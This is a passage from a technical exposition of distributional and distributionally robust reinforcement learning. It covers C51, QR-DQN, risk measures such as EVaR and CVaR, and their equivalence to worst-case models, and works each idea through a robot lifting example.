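| Xu and Mannor | Distributions over transition models | None; confidence sets define it | Adversary |
| Smirnova and colleagues | Policies | Current policy | Adversary |
| Group robustness | Mixtures of tasks | None, or the usual mixture | Adversary |
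| Trust region | Policies | Previous policy | Agent |
| Fine-tuning penalty | All policies, at a price | Reference model | Agent |

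## What does distributional reinforcement learning do instead?

Distributional reinforcement learning learns the whole return distribution under a single model, without an uncertainty set or an adversary. For the risky action, an ordinary method learns only the mean return, 9, while a distributional method learns that the return is 0 with probability 0.1 and 10 with probability 0.9.

The mean of that distribution is still 9. Most distributional algorithms choose the action with the highest mean, so the agent, like an ordinary one, prefers the risky action to the safe one, which is worth 8. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that two actions with the same mean can carry very different risks. An agent could use the distribution to avoid bad outcomes, but the algorithms described here don't.

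### The distributional Bellman equation

Researchers have studied return distributions since the 1970s, mostly for special purposes such as controlling risk. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, argued that agents should learn them in any case. Their starting point is a version of the Bellman equation without the averages:

G(s, a) =ᴰ r(s, a) + γ G(S′, A′).

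Here G(s, a) is the random return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy, S′ is the random next state, and A′ is the policy's action there. The sign =ᴰ means both sides have the same probability distribution. Taking the mean of both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation. Most papers use Z instead of G, and some early ones call the return distribution the value distribution.

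The robot that earns 1 for each attempted lift shows how the equation works. Its grip slips on 10 per cent of attempts, after which it earns nothing more, and γ = 0.9. We start by guessing that the return is certain to be 0. Applying the right-hand side once gives a return of 1 for certain. The second application gives 1 with probability 0.1 and 1.9 with probability 0.9, and the third gives 1, 1.9 and 2.71 with probabilities 0.1, 0.09 and 0.81. In the limit, the mean is the nominal value found earlier, 5.26, but the distribution also shows a 10 per cent chance of earning only 1 and about the same chance of earning more than 9.

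The robust value of this task was 3.02 for a KL ball with δ = 0.1. That number is also a mean, but in an environment where the grip slips more often. A single run can earn less than 3.02, and about 27 per cent of runs do even under the nominal model.

For a fixed policy, Bellemare and colleagues show that each update shrinks the largest Wasserstein distance between two guesses by at least the factor γ. Repeated updates therefore converge to the true return distribution from any starting point. KL divergence and total variation need not shrink. Suppose one guess puts all its probability on a return of 0 and another puts all of it on a return of 1. An update with γ = 0.9 reduces the Wasserstein distance between them from 1 to 0.9. But the two guesses still have no outcome in common, so the total variation distance is still 1 and the KL divergence is still infinite.

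Convergence is harder to guarantee when the agent is also improving its policy. The means still converge at the usual rate, but the distributions may not, because a tiny error can change which action looks best. Suppose the safe action were worth 8.99 and the agent's estimate of every outcome of the risky action were 0.02 too low. The agent would switch to the safe action, which changes the state's mean return by only 0.01. But it would predict a certain return of 8.99 instead of a gamble between 0 and 10, and that prediction is a Wasserstein distance of 1.81 from the correct distribution.

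Exact ties cause a similar problem. If the risky action failed 20 per cent of the time, both actions would be worth 8 on average, and an agent that broke ties inconsistently could alternate forever between predicting a guaranteed 8 and predicting a gamble. Bellemare and colleagues construct a two-state problem in which this happens, but leave open whether such instability matters in practice.

### C51 and its use of KL divergence

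C51, the algorithm that Bellemare and colleagues built on this equation, extends the deep Q-network (DQN). DQN is a 2015 algorithm that trains a neural network to predict the mean return of each action in Atari video games. In place of each mean, C51 predicts probabilities for 51 fixed returns, called atoms. They are evenly spaced from −10 to 10, so neighbouring atoms are 0.4 apart. Each piece of training data is a transition, made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. For each transition, the algorithm takes these steps:

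1. In the next state, compute the mean return of every action from its 51 probabilities and select the action with the highest mean.
2. Multiply each atom by γ and add the reward. Replace any result above 10 with 10 and any result below −10 with −10.
3. Split the probability of each shifted atom between the two fixed atoms on either side of it, with more going to the closer one. This is the projection.
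4. Adjust the network to reduce KL(target‖prediction), where the target is the projected distribution and the prediction is the network's output for the original state and action.

Suppose the agent earns a reward of 0.1 on the way to a state where the return is 0 with probability 0.1 and 10 with probability 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the two returns become 0.1 and 9.1. Neither is an atom, so the projection splits each one's probability between the atoms on either side: 0 gets 0.075, 0.4 gets 0.025, 8.8 gets 0.225 and 9.2 gets 0.675. The mean is still 8.2, but the distribution is slightly more spread out.

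This extra spread can build up over many updates. Bellemare and colleagues were surprised that the predicted distributions often looked like bell curves, even though the Atari games they used were deterministic, and they suspected that the fixed atoms were the cause. A wide predicted distribution therefore doesn't always mean that the environment is very random.

The KL divergence in the last step is a training loss. It measures the error in a predicted return distribution, and training pushes it towards zero. If the network gives the risky action a 0.2 chance of returning 0 and the target is 0.1, the loss is 0.0367. The same number appeared earlier as the KL divergence between two models of the environment, but C51 has no radius and doesn't look for a worst case. Implementations usually minimise the cross-entropy, −Σ target × log(prediction), which differs from the KL divergence only by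 a term that the network can't affect.

Since the updates converge in Wasserstein distance, that distance might seem the natural loss. The trouble is that the network learns from one sampled outcome at a time. Suppose it predicts a return of 10 with probability p and a return of 0 otherwise. Its average Wasserstein distance from the sampled outcomes of the risky action is

0.9 × 10(1 − p) + 0.1 × 10p = 9 − 8p,

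which is smallest at p = 1. A network trained this way would learn that the risky action never fails. The average cross-entropy is smallest at the correct value, p = 0.9.

C51 therefore used one distance in its theory and another in its training. In *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) later connected the projection to a third, the Cramér distance, and proved that sample-based categorical algorithms converge.

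### Quantile regression

C51 fixes the possible returns and learns their probabilities. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, an algorithm that instead learns N returns and fixes the probability of each at 1/N. Each prediction estimates a quantile, which is the return that a given fraction of outcomes fall below. With N = 10, the fractions are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95.

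Suppose θ is the current estimate for the fraction τ, and y is a sampled return. The quantile regression loss is

τ × (y − θ) if y is at least θ, and (1 − τ) × (θ − y) if y is below θ.

For a small τ, an estimate that is too high is penalized much more per unit of error than one that is too low, so the estimate settles near the bottom of the distribution. Dabney and colleagues swap the two weights when they describe this in words, but their formula is correct. Each sample y moves the estimate θ up by τ times the step size if y is at least θ, and otherwise down by 1 − τ times the step size.

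For the risky action, an estimate of 5 for the fraction 0.05 rises by 0.05 steps on nine samples in ten and falls by 0.95 steps on the other. It therefore falls by 0.05 steps on average until it reaches 0. An estimate of 5 for the fraction 0.15 rises by 0.05 steps on average and ends at 10. The remaining eight estimates also end at 10, so one is at 0 and nine are at 10, with the correct mean of 9.

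With too few quantiles, the predictions miss rare failures. If N = 4, the lowest fraction is 0.125, which is more than the failure probability, so all four predictions end at 10 and the agent overestimates the mean. Dabney and colleagues used N = 200 in their Atari experiments, which makes the lowest fraction 0.0025. Under the plain quantile loss, a failure that happens less than once in 400 attempts then has no effect on the final predictions, however bad it is.

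Unlike C51, QR-DQN doesn't need a range of returns chosen in advance. Dabney and colleagues also proved that the Bellman update followed by their projection is a contraction in the form of the Wasserstein distance that measures the largest gap between matching quantiles of two distributions. *QUOTA* (2018) describes the next development, the implicit quantile network (IQN), which learns the quantile function directly instead of a fixed list of quantiles.

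### From Atari records to a common component

Both algorithms set records on a collection of 57 Atari games. The table gives their best scores over 200 million frames of training, where 100 per cent is the human reference score.

| Algorithm | Mean score | Median score | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 79% | 24 |
| C51 | 701% | 178% | 40 |
| QR-DQN | 915% | 211% | 41 |

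The median is the better guide, because a few games with very high scores dominate the mean. Bellemare and colleagues first reported a mean of 1,010 per cent for C51, but they had let one game, Atlantis, run past the usual 30-minute limit. Applying the limit lowered the Atlantis score from 22,824 to 5,199 per cent, which alone reduced the mean to 701 per cent.

Newer agents have since passed these results. On 60 games, *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) reports mean scores of 2.3 times the human level for DQN, 4.2 for Rainbow (which combines C51 with other improvements to DQN), 5.3 for a variant of IQN and 21.6 for its own agent. Researchers still use Rainbow and IQN as baselines. For example, *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) tests them alongside the more recent DreamerV3.

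C51's prediction method is now common in simulated robot control. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes categorical value learning as "widely adopted" for algorithms that learn from stored experience. One such algorithm, SimbaV2, from *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), replaced a squared-error loss with a KL loss because outliers distorted the squared error. In *D2 Actor Critic* (2025), removing the distributional prediction from the algorithm clearly reduced performance on three locomotion tasks.

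The fixed atoms remain a weakness. According to *FastDSAC* (2026), a paper on simulated humanoid robots, the right range of returns can differ from task to task, and a limited number of atoms makes the value estimates less precise.

### Why it helps an agent that acts on the mean

These gains are puzzling, because the agent calculates a whole distribution and then uses only its mean. Bellemare and colleagues argued that the distribution matters when a neural network has to approximate the values. They suggested several reasons:

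- Averaging over distributions may dampen the instability that occurs when small errors change the best action.
- Two situations that look identical to the agent can lead to different returns, and a distribution can represent both instead of blending them.
- Predicting many probabilities may teach the network more about the game than predicting one number.
- KL divergence between categorical distributions is an easy loss to minimise.

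*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) tested the last explanation by keeping the cross-entropy loss and removing the return distribution. Its preferred method, HL-Gauss, calculates an ordinary mean target and spreads it over nearby atoms as a small bell curve. The network still outputs probabilities, but the designer chooses the width of the curve. In a state that always leads to the risky action, C51 would learn peaks near 0 and 10, while HL-Gauss would learn one peak near 9.

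HL-Gauss scored higher than C51 across 60 Atari games, and both scored higher than training with squared error. Farebrother and colleagues concluded that the loss is perhaps more important to C51's success than the return distribution. Changing the network to output probabilities but keeping the squared-error loss brought no gain, which supports their view.

They also found that the benefit depends on randomness. Their Atari games normally repeat the agent's previous action 25 per cent of the time. Without these random repeats, HL-Gauss and squared error performed about equally well, and both did better than C51. (One figure caption states the opposite about HL-Gauss and squared error, apparently by mistake.)

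*Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) concluded that a better-behaved loss can't be the only reason for C51's performance. However, its own distributional algorithm had a worse performance guarantee than learning only the mean. In more recent theory, distributional learning has an advantage in some problems. *The Benefits of Being Distributional* (2023) proves guarantees that become tighter when the best policy has a low cost, and *More Benefits of Being Distributional* (2024) proves tighter guarantees that depend on the variance.

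The most direct evidence for deep networks, from Farebrother and colleagues, suggests that much of the gain comes from the training loss. The gain also isn't universal. Sun (2024) reports in *Advances in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary algorithm outperformed its C51 version on two simulated robots, Humanoid and Walker2d.

### How the three approaches differ

A return distribution describes how returns vary by chance under one model. Bellemare and colleagues state that it represents the "intrinsic randomness" of the agent's interactions, not uncertainty about the environment, and Dabney and colleagues make the same point. If the risky action fails once in ten trials, the learned distribution gives failure a probability of 0.1. The distribution is the same after 100 failures in 1,000 trials, although the estimate is far more reliable.

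A robust agent that sets its radius by Iyengar's formula takes the safe action in the first case and the risky one in the second. A distributional agent that acts on the mean takes the risky action in both cases. The table compares the approaches on the same example, with δ = 0.1 for the robust method.

| | Ordinary | Robust, with a KL ball | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is a distribution? | The next state | The next state, with many candidates | The next state and the return |
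| Models considered | One | Every model in the ball | One |
| What the agent learns | Mean return | Worst mean return in the ball | Whole return distribution |
| What the agent maximises | Mean return | Worst mean return | Usually the mean return |
| Result for the risky action | 9 | 7.43 | 0 with probability 0.1, 10 with probability 0.9 |
| Chosen action | Risky | Safe | Risky |
| Mean return if the true failure rate is 0.3 | 7 | 8 | 7 |

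### Are distributional methods more robust?

Some researchers call distributional methods more robust, but they mean robust to a different problem. In *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2021) studied agents that receive inaccurate information about the current state during training, as a robot with a faulty sensor would. The noise changes what the agent observes but not the transition probabilities.

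They tested random noise, drawn from a normal distribution, and adversarial noise, a small change to each observation calculated to mislead the agent. For each algorithm, they divided the final return with noise by the final return without it. The table gives some of these ratios as percentages. The ordinary algorithm is DQN in the first four rows and soft actor-critic in the last two.

| Task and noise level | Ordinary | C51 version | QR-DQN |
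|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, random, 0.1 | 28.6 | 47.3 | 43.4 |
| CartPole, adversarial, 0.05 | 34.8 | 75.6 | 26.0 |
| Breakout, random, 0.05 | about 0 | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| Breakout, adversarial, 0.001 | about 0 | 6.3 | 132.6 |
| Ant, adversarial, 0.03 | about 0 | 48.3 | not tested |
| Humanoidstandup, adversarial, 0.03 | 92.1 | 91.8 | not tested |

The distributional algorithms usually kept more of their performance, sometimes when the ordinary one failed completely. But QR-DQN did worse than DQN under one level of adversarial noise on CartPole, and C51 lost almost all of its performance under the stronger attack on Breakout. The CartPole figures come from 200 runs and the Breakout figures from only three, so a ratio such as 132.6 per cent may be partly luck. The ratios also don't show absolute performance. An algorithm with a low score in clean conditions can keep most of it and still score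 lower than another algorithm.

Sun and colleagues attribute the advantage to the size of the training updates. With squared error, the gradient grows with the prediction error, so a badly distorted observation can cause a very large update. They prove that for C51's loss with a linear model, the gradient with respect to the state's features can't exceed k × l, however strong the noise is, where k is the number of atoms and l limits the size of the weights.

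However, the proof relies on the cross-entropy loss, not on the return distribution, so it should apply to HL-Gauss as well. Farebrother and colleagues found that HL-Gauss also tolerated noise better than squared error when they added it randomly to the rewards in stored data. Dabney and colleagues note that standard DQN already clips its gradients, so the explanation may not fully account for the DQN results.

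Sun and colleagues also prove that the distributional Bellman update for a fixed policy still converges when observations are noisy. (Their proof uses the Wasserstein distance. They remark as background that the update also contracts in KL divergence, but this conflicts with the result of Bellemare and colleagues.) Convergence doesn't guarantee good performance, because the update converges to the policy's returns when it acts on the noisy observations, which may be much lower than its returns with accurate ones.

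None of this gives a guarantee over a set of transition models. The experiments measure average performance at a few noise levels, whereas a robust value is a lower bound on expected return for every model in the uncertainty set. A robot trained with a noisy camera may learn to lift objects despite the blurred image. But if it trained on a dry floor, where 10 per cent of lifts fail, its return distribution will still reflect that rate when it reaches a wet floor, where 30 per cent fail. To account for the wet floor beforehand, the designer has to include it in the training data or in an uncertainty set.

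## Why can a worst case over models equal a risk measure of one model?

For a single decision, a robust agent and a distributional agent can compute the same value. The risky action's robust value at δ = 0.1 is 7.43. An agent that knows only the action's nominal return distribution can also get 7.43 by applying the entropic value-at-risk. This is a risk measure, here meaning a rule that turns a distribution of returns into one number and gives bad outcomes extra weight. Over several steps, the two calculations usually give different results.

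### Three adversaries and three risk measures

The lecture slides by Petrik (2023), *Safe RL*, define the three risk measures that matter here. The entropic risk measure of a random return X is

−(1/β) log E[ exp(−βX) ],

where a larger β means more caution. With β = 1/λ, it is the first term of the dual function for the KL ball. It is also the worst case for an adversary that pays λ for each unit of divergence and has no fixed radius:

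min over P of { E_P[X] + λ KL(P‖P0) } = −λ log E_P0[ exp(−X/λ) ].

With λ = 8.81, the adversary raises the risky action's failure probability to 0.257, which lowers the mean to 7.43. The KL penalty adds 0.88, for a total of 8.31. This is more than the 8 from the safe action, so an agent facing this penalty chooses the risky action. An agent facing the KL ball with δ = 0.1 chooses the safe action, even though both adversaries choose the same model.

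The entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) at level α searches over β:

EVaR_α[X] = max over β > 0 of { −(1/β) log E[ exp(−βX) ] + (log α)/β }.

Setting α = exp(−δ) in the EVaR formula gives the dual formula for the KL ball, so the robust value at δ = 0.1 is the EVaR at level α of about 0.905. Level 1 gives the mean, and lower levels are more cautious. Some authors write 1 − α for the same level, and Petrik's slides use both conventions.

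Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. The matching adversary can change the probability of each next state, but only to at most 1/α times its nominal value. With α = 0.2, it can raise the failure probability from 0.1 to 0.5, which leaves a mean of 5. We get the same number directly from the return distribution, because half of the worst 20 per cent of outcomes are failures and half are successes. Petrik warns against the common shortcut of averaging all outcomes at or below the 20 per cent quantile. That quantile is 10 here, so the shortcut averages every outcome and gives 9.

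| Limit on the adversary | Risk measure | Value of the risky action |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 8.81 per unit of KL divergence | Entropic risk, β = 0.1135 | 8.31 |
| KL divergence at most 0.1 | EVaR, level 0.905 | 7.43 |
| No outcome more than 5 times as likely | CVaR, level 0.2 | 5.00 |

Suppose the adversary keeps only an event of nominal probability α and rescales its probabilities to add up to one. Every outcome in the event becomes 1/α times as likely, so the KL divergence is log(1/α), which equals δ when α = exp(−δ). More generally, if the ratio P/P0 never exceeds 1/α, the KL divergence can't exceed log(1/α), because it is the average logarithm of that ratio under P. The KL ball of radius δ therefore contains every distribution that the CVaR adversary could choose at level exp(−δ), so EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same level. At level 0.905, the risky action has a CVaR of 8.89 and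 an EVaR of 7.43.

### Why the two descriptions agree

The agreement holds beyond these formulas. For any fixed model, the mean is a linear function of the outcome values, so a worst case over models is a minimum of linear functions, which is concave. Conversely, a concave function is the minimum of its tangent planes. If the function never falls when an outcome improves, the slopes of those planes can't be negative. If adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the result, the slopes add up to one. Slopes that meet both conditions are probabilities, so each tangent plane is a mean under some model, possibly plus a penalty.

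*Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) states the classical theorem behind this argument, that every risk measure with these three properties is a worst-case mean with a penalty that depends on the model. A hard uncertainty set is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside it.

Each outcome's probability under the worst model is therefore the rate at which the risk measure changes with that outcome's value. For example, the worst-case probability of a failed lift is 0.257, so raising the value of a failed lift from 0 to 0.1 would raise the EVaR by about 0.0257.

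A hard set also makes the agent's preferences independent of the unit of reward. Suppose the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, so the risky action gives 100 or 0 and the safe action gives 80. The EVaR of the risky action rises to 74.3, and the agent still prefers the safe action. But the entropic risk with λ = 8.81 is now only 20.3, so an agent that previously took the gamble now refuses it. To keep the same preferences, the designer has to rescale λ as well. Petrik considers the entropic measure often impractical because of this dependence on scale.

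Some uncertainty sets have no matching risk measure that needs only the return distribution. The safe action's return is always 8, and every sensible risk measure of a constant is that constant. The worst case over the KL ball is also 8, but a total-variation ball or the likelihood set lets the adversary add an outcome that has zero probability under the nominal model. The robust value then depends on how bad that outcome is, which can't be determined from the nominal return distribution.

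Even when the worst case and the risk measure are equal, people may have different reasons for using them. A designer who sets the radius by the chi-square formula is using EVaR at level 0.908 after 20 trials and 0.998 after 1,000, because the radius shrinks as data accumulate. Someone who uses EVaR only because they dislike risk has no reason to change the level as they collect more data.

### Two steps

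With a KL ball at every state-action pair, the robust Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ EVaR_α[V(s′)] ], with α = exp(−δ).

The value V(s′) already contains an EVaR over the following step, and so on, so the risk measure is nested, or iterated. Zhang and colleagues prove the equivalence for any penalty that comes from a risk measure with the three properties above.

A different adversary chooses a distribution of complete trajectories from one KL ball around the model's distribution. We can treat each trajectory as one outcome and repeat the one-step argument, so the worst-case mean return is the EVaR of the total return. In control theory, Petersen, James and Dupuis (2000) studied constraints on relative entropy for whole sequences of disturbances, and the economists Hansen and Sargent developed related ideas.

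Suppose a robot attempts two lifts, each with a nominal failure probability of 0.1, and receives a reward of 10 if it completes its task. We consider two tasks: one requires both lifts to succeed, while in the other the second lift is a retry and one success is enough.

| Task | Nominal mean | Ball at each lift, δ = 0.1 | Ball on the whole run, δ = 0.1 | Ball on the whole run, δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
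| Both lifts must succeed | 8.10 | 5.52 | 6.18 | 5.31 |
| One success is enough | 9.90 | 9.34 | 9.19 | 8.78 |

With δ = 0.1 in both cases, separate balls are more pessimistic for the first task and less pessimistic for the second. The reason is the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(whole run) = KL(first step) + average KL(second step),

where the average is over first-step outcomes under the adversary's model. A large change at the second step costs little if the run rarely gets there. In the retry task, the adversary raises the first failure probability only to 0.164, at a cost of 0.020. It then raises the failure probability of the retry to 0.49, far beyond the 0.257 that a separate ball allows. That change has a divergence of 0.49, but the robot needs the retry in only 16.4 per cent of runs, so the cost is 0.080.

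The chain rule also explains the last column. If each of the two steps has a divergence of at most 0.1, the total is at most 0.2, so the whole-run ball with δ = 0.2 contains every model that the separate balls allow.

A nested risk measure depends on when the agent learns about its outcome, as well as on how likely each outcome is. A single gamble that returns 10 with probability 0.81 has the same return distribution as the task with two required lifts. The gamble's robust value is 6.18, compared with 5.52 for the two lifts, because the adversary can change only one step. A learner therefore can't compute the nested value from the distribution of the total return alone.

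The gap can be large over a long run. The robot that earned 1 per attempted lift until its grip slipped had a robust value of 3.02 with γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, while the EVaR of its total return at the same level is about 4.06. If the slip rate is constant, the separate balls cover rates up to 0.257, but the whole-run ball covers them only up to about 0.157.

### Time consistency

A plan is time-consistent if the agent still wants to follow it at later steps. Maximising the EVaR of the total return can produce a plan that is not time-consistent. Suppose that after a failed first lift, the robot can either retry for a chance at 10 or stop and collect 7. Before the first lift, the plan to stop has an EVaR of 9.23 and the plan to retry has an EVaR of 9.19, so the agent plans to stop. If the first lift fails and the agent draws a new KL ball with δ = 0.1, retrying has an EVaR of 7.43, which is more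 than the 7 from stopping, so the agent now prefers to retry.

The robust Bellman equation avoids this conflict by assigning the later judgement, 7.43, to the situation after a failure and computing the earlier value from it. An adversary with separate balls has the same options after a failure whatever it did before, so the past doesn't change the later decision. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* recounts that Epstein and Schneider required rectangularity because it gives worst-case preferences a recursive form and makes them time-consistent.

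Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel argue more broadly that using Bellman's principle determines how the problem can account for risk in the return. The ordinary Bellman equation relies on the tower property, which is that the average of conditional averages equals the overall average. According to Petrik, the entropic risk measure also has this property, but CVaR and EVaR don't.

Entropic risk has this property because of the chain rule. Penalizing the divergence of the whole run with weight λ is the same as penalizing the divergence at each step with weight λ, but limiting the divergence at each step separately is not the same as limiting the total. When both lifts must succeed, entropic risk with λ = 8.81 is 7.03 whether we calculate it from the total return or work backwards one lift at a time.

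This gives a way to maximise the EVaR of the total return. Petrik describes it as a two-stage search:

1. Fix λ and solve the entropic problem backwards, one decision per state.
2. Subtract λδ from the result, repeat for other values of λ, and keep the best policy.

In the example, the best λ is 2.64. With this λ, retrying after a failure is worth 5.59 and stopping is worth 7, so the method finds the plan to stop. The agent has to keep using the same λ after the failure instead of starting again with a new ball.

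The search over λ is harder than for a single expectation. For a fixed policy, the function is concave in λ, but its maximum over policies may have several peaks. In this example, the maximum peaks at 9.23 (λ = 2.64) and 9.19 (λ = 4.63), with a dip to 9.18 between them. Bisection could stop at the lower peak, so Petrik evaluates a grid of λ values.

With discounting, the agent must use λ/γ^t at step t to get the entropic risk of the total discounted return. If γ = 0.9, λ/γ^t grows tenfold in about 22 steps, so the agent becomes nearly risk-neutral about later decisions. Zhang and colleagues keep λ constant and discount the penalty together with the rewards. Their policy can use the same rule at every step, but its value is a nested entropic risk, which differs from the entropic risk of the total discounted return.

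In Petrik's comparison on five test problems, the policies built for total-return EVaR scored higher than the nested EVaR policies on all five, with 67.4 against about 0 on one. The nested policies scored lower than risk-neutral ones on four. The scores apparently measure total-return EVaR, which the nested policies weren't built to maximise, and they give little information about performance when transition probabilities change. But they suggest that a robust policy can be a poor choice for someone who only wants to avoid bad luck under a known model.

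### Work that connects the two fields

Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, proved two of these equivalences for multi-step problems. If the adversary has a separate cap of 1/α on every probability ratio, the robust problem is the same as minimising iterated CVaR of the cost. If a KL penalty replaces the caps, it is the same as minimising E[exp(γC)], where C is the total cost and γ is a risk parameter, not the discount factor. Osogami's formulas multiply the KL divergence by γ, but they should divide it by γ, as Zhang and colleagues do.

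Osogami aimed partly to make nested risk measures easier to interpret. An iterated CVaR is hard to explain as a property of returns, but the cap on probabilities has a clear meaning at every step. He also found the cap inflexible, because a small α removes good outcomes. For the risky action, α = 0.1 already lets the adversary make failure certain. His more general sets limit the most pessimistic probabilities without excluding good outcomes.

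CVaR of the total return also has a robust interpretation. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) showed that it equals the worst expected cost when changes to the model must stay within a fixed error budget for the whole run. For the task in which both lifts must succeed, the CVaR of the worst 20 per cent of total returns is 0.5, while the nested version is 2.5. The nested measure is therefore less pessimistic at this CVaR level, which is the opposite of the EVaR result for the same task.

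Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, derive a Bellman equation for a broad class of nested risk measures and connect them to distributionally robust problems. Their paper on distributionally robust decision processes identifies cases in which the robust problem also equals a single coherent risk measure of the total cost, where "coherent" means that the measure equals a worst case over a hard set of models. One condition is that a larger random disturbance always leads to a higher state and a higher cost, as when higher demand always raises cost. Another is that the set contains one reweighting that is the most extreme whatever the values are. The adversary then uses the same reweighted disturbance in every state, and the problem becomes an ordinary decision process under that distribution.

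A cap on probability ratios satisfies the second condition, but a KL ball generally doesn't, because its optimal λ changes with the values, which changes the shape of the tilt. Even when the conditions hold, the set contains only models in which disturbances at different steps are independent, so it is not a KL ball on trajectories.

Shapiro and Li (2024), in *Distributionally robust stochastic optimal control*, distinguish an adversary that reacts to the history from one that commits to a distribution for each step in advance. In the earlier sorting machine example, the agent gets 0.5 if the adversary commits in advance and 0.28 if the adversary reacts to the starting state.

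These results suggest that a designer could train a distributional algorithm and then use the learned return distribution to compute the EVaR of a policy's total return. If the learned distribution is accurate, the EVaR is a lower bound on the mean return under every model whose whole-run divergence is at most δ. The earlier approximation from the mean and standard deviation gives 4.04 for the repeated lift, close to the exact 4.06. Both values are reliable only if the algorithm has learned the bad outcomes. The QR-DQN version with four quantiles predicted a return of 10 with certainty for the risky action, so its EVaR would also be 10.

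A risk measure can also apply to doubt about the model itself. Petrik uses the name "soft-robust" for methods that compute a policy's mean return under each possible model and then take a risk measure across models. The earlier KL ball around the mixture of wet and dry floors fits this description. The mean return was 9.5 on dry floors and 7 on wet ones, and its EVaR across floors at level 0.905 is the earlier worst-case value of 8.51. (Zhang and colleagues use "soft robust" for a penalty on the adversary, which is a different idea.)

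In 2023, Petrik listed distributional methods for risk aversion and a unified treatment of risk and robustness as open research questions. Coache and Jaimungal's 2025 method addresses both risk and robustness, using an uncertainty set and a risk measure that applies at each step.

### Robustness from random actions

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for unpredictable actions. Its objective over T steps is

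J(π; p, r) = E[ Σ r(s, a) + Σ H_π(a | s) ],

where p is the transition model and H_π is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, a measure of how random they are. Soft actor-critic is one such algorithm. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that this bonus protects against certain changes in rewards and transitions.

An example with two actions that each give a reward of 10 illustrates the reward result. Suppose the adversary may lower the two rewards by x and y, where negative values raise them, as long as exp(x) + exp(y) is at most 2. If the agent always takes the first action, the adversary can lower its reward by almost log 2, or about 0.69, by greatly raising the reward of the unused action. If the agent chooses by tossing a fair coin, no permitted change lowers its average reward. The difference between these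 two worst cases, log 2, is the entropy of a fair coin.

For transitions, the agent must train on a modified reward,

r̄ = (1/T) log r + H(s′ | s, a),

which adds a bonus for random next states. The original reward r must be positive and the entropy of the next state finite. The adversary may choose any model p̃ for which the average of

Σ over time of log( Σ over a′, s′ of p(s′ | s, a′) / p̃(s′ | s, a′) )

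is at most ε, where the average is over runs of the policy in the original environment. With discrete states and actions, the argument has three steps:

1. Write the mean return under p̃ as a reweighted mean under p. Since the logarithm is concave, the log of this mean is at least the average of log Σ r − Σ log(p/p̃).
2. By the same property, log Σ r is at least log T + (1/T) Σ log r.
3. At each step, the average of log(p/p̃) is at most the log of the unweighted sum of ratios minus the entropy of the action and next state together. Over the run, the adversary's changes therefore cost at most ε minus the total entropy.

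Putting these together gives

mean return under p̃ ≥ T exp( J(π; p, r̄) − ε ).

The entropy terms in J come from the third step, where randomness uses up part of the adversary's budget. Eysenbach and Levine's printed bound leaves out ε, which can't be right. Without ε, a one-step task where the reward is always 10, with two equally likely actions and a deterministic next state, would have a guaranteed return of 20. For a fixed ε, the correction doesn't change which policy maximises the bound.

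This robust set is not a KL ball. The sum gives every next state equal weight, and a transition that is impossible under p adds nothing to the sum, so the adversary can introduce new transitions. This fits a demonstration in which Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot to push an object and then added an obstacle. The maximum-entropy policy used many routes and often got around the obstacle, while the ordinary policy almost always hit it.

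The guarantee is a lower bound, so maximising it may not give the best robust policy. Calculating r̄ requires knowing the transition model, unless the next state is equally random everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine also found that robustness requires a fairly large entropy bonus, and they stress that the agent isn't robust with respect to the reward it trains on.

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves more generally that for any set of reward functions, there is a single reward that makes maximum-entropy learning produce a robust policy. The proof sets this reward to r(s, a) = log π⋆(a | s), where π⋆ is the robust policy, so the designer has to solve the robust problem before knowing which reward to use.

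## How much data does learning with a KL ball need?

Computing a robust policy requires a nominal model, which an agent usually has to learn from samples. With a KL ball, the agent can need far more samples than an ordinary agent does. The difference depends on the radius δ and on p, the smallest positive transition probability of the nominal model.

The sample complexity of an algorithm is the number of samples it needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best possible from every state. Most results assume a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. The learner draws n next states for each of the |S||A| state-action pairs, uses the observed frequencies as its nominal model and runs robust value iteration. It can sample rarely visited states without having to reach them, so the sample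 complexity measures only the statistical difficulty of learning a robust policy.

Ordinary reinforcement learning is the benchmark. With rewards between 0 and 1, it takes on the order of

|S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

samples, and no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case. "On the order of" leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. If γ = 0.9, values lie between 0 and 10, and an accuracy of 0.1 takes about 100,000 samples per state-action pair before constants.

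### Why rare transitions matter

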